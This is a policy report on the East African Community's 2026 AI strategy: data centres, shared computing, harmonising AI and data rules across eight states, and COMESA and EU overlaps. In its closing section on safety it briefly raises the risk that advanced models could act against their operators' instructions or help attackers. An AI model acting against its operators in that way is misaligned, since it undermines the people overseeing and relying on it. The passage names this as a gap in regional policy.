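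Limited power supply does not fully explain the delay. Sandy Okoth of Kenya's investment agency said in allAfrica's report that the companies planned to start with 100 MW and grow to 1,000 MW. Kenya can generate about 3,000 MW and uses about 2,400 MW at peak. The full project would have needed about a third of the country's capacity, but the first stage needed only about 3%, well within the roughly 600 MW to spare at peak.

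Okoth considered financial risk the main obstacle. The companies asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year, and talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Taxpayers would have had to pay even if few customers came. Karuma and any centre the regional fund might support have the same problem, because cheap electricity does not guarantee customers.

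Jaiswal (2026) reported for Reuters that John Tanui, a senior Kenyan official, said Microsoft's project was "not failed or withdrawn". In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it the company's most stalled African project.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karuma, Uganda | Synectics Technologies | 100 MW | Due to open in stages; no opening reported |
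| Olkaria, Kenya | Microsoft and G42 | 100 MW, then 1,000 MW | Stalled |
| Tatu City, Kenya | Nxtra, part of Airtel Africa | 44 MW | Under construction from September 2025, due in 2026 |
| Mombasa, Kenya | Amaco Energy Group, Greece | $1.5 billion | Proposed in August |

*Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Amaco would avoid the national grid. That would deal with the power shortage but not the shortage of guaranteed customers.

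All these plans are large by local standards. Kenya has 19 data centres, Tanzania 11, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four each, and Rwanda three, according to allAfrica. East Africa's data centres used a combined 30 MW in 2025, so Nxtra's site alone could more than double the total.

### Whether the eight countries should share

In resolution 6, the ministers proposed shared computing "to reduce duplication". Mahlet Teshome Kebede of the African Union Commission told the conference that no country could sustain such infrastructure alone.

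The East African countries would need fewer chips if they shared a regional computing centre. Suppose each of the eight countries buys 100 chips for its researchers, who keep them busy 30% of the time. The 800 chips do as much work as 240 running constantly. A shared centre that kept its chips busy 80% of the time could do the same work with 300 chips, 500 fewer, and a team with a large project could use all 300 at once. For a regional centre, the governments could also jointly promise a developer more customers than one government could alone, which might have helped at Olkaria.

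Politics is the main difficulty, because every government would like to be the host. Uganda and Kenya already have competing projects. Musenero urged the ministers to be as ambitious about AI as the region had been about its standard gauge railway and crude oil pipeline, but neither is an encouraging example of sharing. Kenya and Tanzania built separate railways inland from rival ports. Uganda planned to send its oil through Kenya before choosing a route through Tanzania in 2016, and the French company TotalEnergies owns 62% of the pipeline.

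Conflict makes some forms of sharing unrealistic. The Democratic Republic of the Congo broke off diplomatic relations with Rwanda in January 2025 as the M23 rebels, whom UN experts say Rwanda supports, advanced on the city of Goma. The Congolese government is very unlikely to store its tax or health records in Kigali. Even friendly governments would need compatible data laws before storing such records in each other's countries.

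Rwanda can generate about 406 MW of electricity, so a single 100 MW data centre would take about a quarter of it. If one shared centre lost power, researchers in all eight countries would have to stop work. A second site would protect them, but it would reduce the savings from sharing one centre.

Stanislav Kazanov, an engineer quoted by allAfrica, recommends small data centres next to power plants instead. This would suit models already in use, since a clinic's questions can go to the nearest site. Training a large model is harder to split across sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The Community could therefore let each country host its own public services while all members share one or two larger sites for research, with guaranteed hours for each country. Researchers can use these shared sites without sending them sensitive government records.

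Language data is the easiest thing to share. Kiswahili is an official language of the Community, Somali speakers live in both Somalia and Kenya, and Luo languages are spoken across several borders. Once one country has paid for a good set of recordings, the others can copy it for almost nothing, and they don't have to agree on where to put a data centre. Caroline Asiimwe, who heads the East African Kiswahili Commission, told the conference that Kiswahili was already at an advanced stage but that the region's other languages needed platforms too. A few million dollars would pay for a lot of this work, whereas the same money would rent the Nairobi forum's 171 chips in Africa for only a few months.

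## Common AI rules across eight countries

The ministers in Kigali wanted the eight Partner States to make their AI rules compatible. As of 5 December 2026, none of the eight appears to have an AI law in force, and the Community has not passed one either. Common AI rules would probably help small companies sell AI services abroad, but the rules that hinder these companies today mostly concern personal data and licences.

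### What it means to harmonise rules

Harmonisation means changing national laws so that their requirements are compatible, while each country keeps its own law and regulator. It is easily confused with three other arrangements. The table shows what each would mean for a Ugandan company that makes software for reading chest X-rays and wants to sell it in Rwanda.

| Arrangement | What the company would face in Rwanda |
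|---|---|
| Harmonisation | A Rwandan law and regulator, but much the same requirements as at home |
| Identical law | The same text as at home, which a Rwandan regulator might interpret differently |
| Mutual recognition | No second approval, because Rwanda accepts the Ugandan one |
| Shared regulator | One application to one regional body |

The Community already has mutual recognition agreements for engineers, architects, accountants and veterinarians, which should let them practise in other Partner States. In October 2026 the ministers were still calling for faster work to bring these agreements into line with the common market protocol, which took effect in 2010, The Observer reported.

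In the declaration, the ministers promised nothing stronger than "harmonized regional data governance frameworks." Monica Musenero wanted to go further and create a single digital market. The ministers left out the AI Council, which might have become a shared regulator. They also left out consumer protection, although Musenero had named weak consumer protection as one of the region's four main problems, according to Sibomana and colleagues.

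### Risk-based regulation

In resolution 11, the ministers called for "risk-based regulatory frameworks" without defining them. The term normally means that the law sets stricter requirements for AI systems whose mistakes could do more harm. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses, imposes strict requirements on high-risk ones and imposes almost none on most others.

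EAC Germany, which described the regional strategy in May, used two examples that fall at opposite ends of this scale. One is a tool that helps clinicians diagnose patients during a disease outbreak. The tool is high-risk because a wrong answer could kill someone, so a regulator might require tests on local patients, records of the tool's errors and a clinician who can overrule it. The other is a weather forecast for a tea farmer in Kericho, Kenya. A bad forecast could cost the farmer money, but farmers have always dealt with bad forecasts, so a notice that the forecast comes from AI might be enough.

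The risk of an AI system depends more on its use than on its software. If a bank used the same forecasts to decide which farmers could borrow, a regulator would have good reason to treat the forecasts as high-risk.

Eight risk-based laws would not necessarily be compatible. If Kenya classed credit scoring as high-risk and Uganda did not, both countries would have carried out resolution 11, but a lender working in both would face two sets of rules. To prevent this, the Partner States would have to agree on a list of high-risk uses and the requirements for each. The declaration contains no such list and does not assign anyone to write one.

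### What the AI strategy contains

The 2026–2031 strategy is subtitled "Ethical, Inclusive, and Sustainable AI for Regional Development". According to EAC Germany, it aims to combine scattered national efforts into a shared approach through compatible policies, cross-border data flows, joint research, and investment in shared infrastructure and skills. It particularly emphasizes work because up to half of jobs are expected to require digital skills by 2030.

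The organisers of the May workshop listed bias, loss of privacy, job losses and digital inequality as risks of AI, according to Okitela. Fortunate Muyambi of EASTECO said the strategy would offer guidelines to prevent misuse. Neither the organisers nor Muyambi explained who would enforce these guidelines or where people could complain.

Suppose a lender trains a credit model on salaried customers in Nairobi and then uses it in Bujumbura, where it wrongly rejects market traders with irregular incomes. A guideline can recommend that the lender check for this kind of bias, but only a regulator or a court can make the lender stop.

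EAC Germany says the AI Alliance will guide the strategy's execution by bringing partners together and supporting work in different sectors. This role suits training and research, which the Alliance already does, but the Alliance has no authority over national regulators. Public accounts of the strategy do not explain how the governance structure that officials discussed at the Digital Leaders Forum would work.

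The Secretariat and EASTECO convened the two-day validation meeting in May at Hotel Africana in Kampala, with support from GIZ. Experts from all eight Partner States attended, along with regional institutions, academics and other participants. Okitela reports that the government experts unanimously considered it critical to draw on the Partner States' existing infrastructure.

ITWeb reported that the meeting validated the text, but did not mention the commitments or roadmap that the organisers had also wanted. The reports of the October meeting, where ministers adopted the strategy, do not mention a roadmap either.

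### The eight countries compared

CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, published the most detailed comparison, the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report*, in July 2026. The report covers only Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, partly because these four had published enough to compare.

Kenya has gone furthest towards an AI law. The government launched a five-year AI strategy in March 2025, and the Senate received an Artificial Intelligence Bill in February 2026. In July the ICT ministry published a draft policy on AI and emerging technologies, which would create a national coordinating council. CIPIT notes that the bill arrived while the government was still writing the policy it was supposed to build on. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already covers some AI. For example, someone refused a loan by an automated system can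 ask for a human to review the decision. The data protection commissioner has issued guidance on registration, impact assessments and data sharing.

Rwanda has a National AI Policy with 14 recommendations and milestones from 2023 to 2028, and it assigned a Responsible AI Office to monitor progress. None of the other three countries in CIPIT's comparison has an office quite like it. Rwanda has no AI law, but its 2021 data protection law requires companies to get authorisation from the National Cyber Security Authority to store personal data abroad. In May 2025 the Cabinet approved a policy on sharing data between public institutions. CIPIT found no published results showing whether Rwanda's readiness for AI has improved between assessments.

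Uganda was still preparing its AI strategy in July, although the ICT ministry had said in April that it would be ready by June. An eleven-member task force is guiding the work. In an earlier survey by the ministry and the International Telecommunication Union, most institutions were unaware of any national AI policy, and none existed at the time. Uganda passed a data protection law in 2019, and an office within the government's IT authority keeps the register and handles complaints. The authority also runs the national data centre, so the office may have to investigate the authority itself.

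Tanzania is drafting an AI strategy and already has a data protection commission and guidance on AI in schools and health care. Somalia passed a data protection law in 2023 and set up an authority to enforce it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo included data protection in its 2023 Digital Code, which also provides for a regulator. Neither Burundi nor South Sudan appears to have a general data protection law or an AI strategy.

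| Partner State | AI strategy or policy | AI law | Data protection law | Data regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Strategy, 2025 | Bill, 2026 | 2019 | Working |
| Rwanda | Policy, 2023 | None | 2021 | Working |
| Uganda | In preparation | None | 2019 | Working |
| Tanzania | Draft | None | 2022 | Working |
| Somalia | None known | None known | 2023 | Set up |
| DR Congo | None known | None known | 2023, in Digital Code | Provided for in law |
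| Burundi | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| South Sudan | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The first four rows are current as of July 2026. There is much less information on the other four countries, and their rows may omit recent changes. The table suggests that the Community could agree on data protection sooner than on AI, because most members already have a data law to start from.

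### Whether common rules would help services cross borders

Speakers in Kigali called for a harmonised framework so that companies could use the same AI system in several countries, according to allAfrica. Their argument is sound, but common AI rules would solve only part of the problem. A company in Nairobi that wants to serve a clinic in Kigali and keep the patients' records on its own servers in Nairobi has to register with Rwanda's cyber security authority and get permission to store the records abroad. Both requirements would still apply if Kenya and Rwanda had identical AI laws.

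Where AI rules apply, compatible ones could save a young company a lot of money. Suppose legal advice, tests and an approval cost $15,000 in each country.

| Arrangement | Cost of entering all eight countries |
|---|---|
| Eight unrelated sets of rules | $120,000 |
| Harmonised rules, with $5,000 for each approval after the first | $50,000 |
| Mutual recognition | $15,000 |

Common rules would make a noticeable difference to a start-up that had won a $10,000 prize in Kigali, but not to Google or Microsoft. They would also make it easier for foreign companies to enter all eight markets at once, so the rules would not automatically serve the ministers' other aim of African ownership. Most members have no AI law today, so a company that sells only in Uganda might have to meet new requirements while gaining nothing from harmonisation.

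The claim about investment is weaker. Investors like predictable rules, as the East African Business Council told the Digital Leaders Forum, but they also care about what the rules require. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021) that investment in European technology start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones after the EU's data law took effect in 2018. This finding doesn't isolate the effect of common rules, because the EU had partly harmonised its data laws long before, but it does show that region-wide rules can coincide with less investment if investors think the rules are costly.

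Rules were also not the reported obstacle to Microsoft's stalled data centre in Kenya.

### COMESA's competing framework

Six of the eight Partner States also belong to the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 countries. Tanzania left in 2000, and South Sudan is not a member. COMESA is writing its own AI rules. ITWeb's *COMESA maps regional AI strategy* describes a four-day meeting in Kigali, supported by the World Bank, where officials began work on a regional strategy. In July 2026 COMESA started consultations on national AI strategies, beginning with Kenya and Zambia. Its stated goal is to "harmonise policies, standards and regulations" (Whitehead, 2026, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*).

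One concern is that Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda will have to follow both the Community's AI framework and COMESA's. Defenders of the Community's plan can argue that this is often possible, because a company can usually satisfy two sets of AI guidelines by meeting the stricter one. Customs unions with different tariffs, by contrast, are incompatible because a border official can charge only one rate on a lorry of sugar. Waitathu reports in *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* that COMESA's frameworks are meant to help its members develop and use AI safely and inclusively. Nothing in that aim conflicts with the Kigali declaration, and both blocs can also build on the African Union's strategy.

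The answer works as long as both frameworks remain general. If one bloc later required companies to store health data at home and the other prohibited such requirements, a government could not obey both. The duplication already takes up officials' time, because the same few people in each ministry have to attend both sets of meetings. Germany pays for one set and the World Bank for the other.

### Kenya and the European Union

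Kenya also opened talks with the European Union in May 2024, without its neighbours, on a data adequacy decision. In such a decision, the European Commission recognises that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send Europeans' data there without extra legal safeguards. This would be valuable to Kenya's outsourcing firms and could help AI companies that want European customers.

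An EU decision to approve Kenya for data transfers would cover only Kenya. It could also make it harder to move data within East Africa, because the EU expects an approved country to control what happens to European data that companies send onwards. A Kenyan firm could not freely pass such data to a partner in South Sudan if South Sudan had no comparable law.

The Community's treaty allows "variable geometry", meaning that some members can move ahead of others. Kenya used this after the Community negotiated a trade agreement with the EU as a bloc. Several members held back, and Kenya went ahead with its own version, which took effect in July 2024. Kenya's standard could also become the region's. EAC Germany treats the EU's AI Act as a benchmark that East Africa can adapt to its own conditions. If Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania brought their data laws up to the standard Kenya has to meet for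 the EU, separate deals would lead to common rules, though the poorest members would be the most likely to fall behind.

### Whether governments would apply the rules

The sceptics' best evidence is the Community's record. In February 2026 officials and business leaders from all eight countries met in Kigali to discuss persistent trade barriers and speed up the customs union and common market, according to UNECA's *East African community dialogue calls for stronger regional action to boost industrialisation* (2026). The protocols for both had been in force for more than fifteen years. Akankwatsa reported that in November the Council was still trying to strengthen the law against discriminatory taxes, road charges and administrative restrictions.

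Supporters of common AI rules can point to the region's agreement on mobile roaming. In 2014 Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda agreed to end high roaming charges on calls between their networks, and cross-border calls rose sharply. South Sudan joined soon afterwards, and other members took longer. The agreement worked without all eight countries because a few willing governments could start, callers saw the benefit at once, and regulators could easily check companies' prices.

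AI rules meet the first of these conditions but hardly meet the other two. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda could agree to accept each other's approvals next year. But few voters would notice, and checking whether a diagnosis tool is biased takes specialists, whom the regulators largely lack. CIPIT names regulators' limited technical capacity as one of the region's main weaknesses. All eight countries could therefore adopt a common rule that works in practice in only two or three of them.

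A narrow agreement on data might be a better start than a broad one on AI. The 2025 East African Internet Governance Forum emphasised harmonising data protection laws. In October 2026 the Partner States also took up digital trade through a regional platform on e-commerce, according to the East African Community.

### Who takes part in writing the rules

People who live with AI decisions, such as borrowers, patients and data labellers, have had little visible part in the regional strategy. Okitela's account of the validation meeting lists governments, regional institutions and academics, and groups everyone else as "other stakeholders". EASTECO does not appear to have invited written comments from the public before the ministers adopted the text. The young innovators' panel in Kigali had asked for young people to have a larger role in writing policy, but the ministers did not include this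 request in the declaration.

Kenya consulted more widely on its draft data policy. Its ICT ministry used surveys, town hall meetings and interviews, and took written comments until 5 June 2026.

A strategy imposes no duties on anyone, but it determines which problems later laws will address. If the workers who label data are absent at that stage, a law may deal carefully with the accuracy of AI models and never mention those workers' pay and conditions. The organisers can reply that the public will have its say when governments turn the strategy into law. The East African Legislative Assembly can hold hearings on a regional bill, and Kenya's constitution requires public participation in lawmaking, but countries with weak parliaments may not hold serious hearings. EASTECO could reduce the problem cheaply by putting its implementation plan out for comment in English, French and Kiswahili.

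### The safety of advanced AI

The declaration contains nothing on the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. None of its fifteen resolutions covers the risk that such models could help people attack computer systems or make weapons, or that they could act against their operators' instructions. The ministers did not promise to test models or report serious incidents. The public accounts of the strategy do not mention these subjects either. Muyambi's guidelines against misuse come closest, but "misuse" could mean anything from students' cheating to fraud.

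One explanation is that no company in East Africa trains models of this kind, and the ministers had more immediate problems, such as a lack of computers and skilled staff. But East African banks, hospitals and ministries will use these models whoever builds them, and the Community's plans depend on foreign models.

The region already has some experience with AI testing, since Kenya's AI safety institute has taken part in joint international tests. Governments also have some power as customers, because they could refuse to buy a model for a public service unless its developer hands over safety test results and promises to report serious failures. The ministers have already committed to revising their procurement systems, so they could add these conditions without building a data centre or waiting for a regional AI law.
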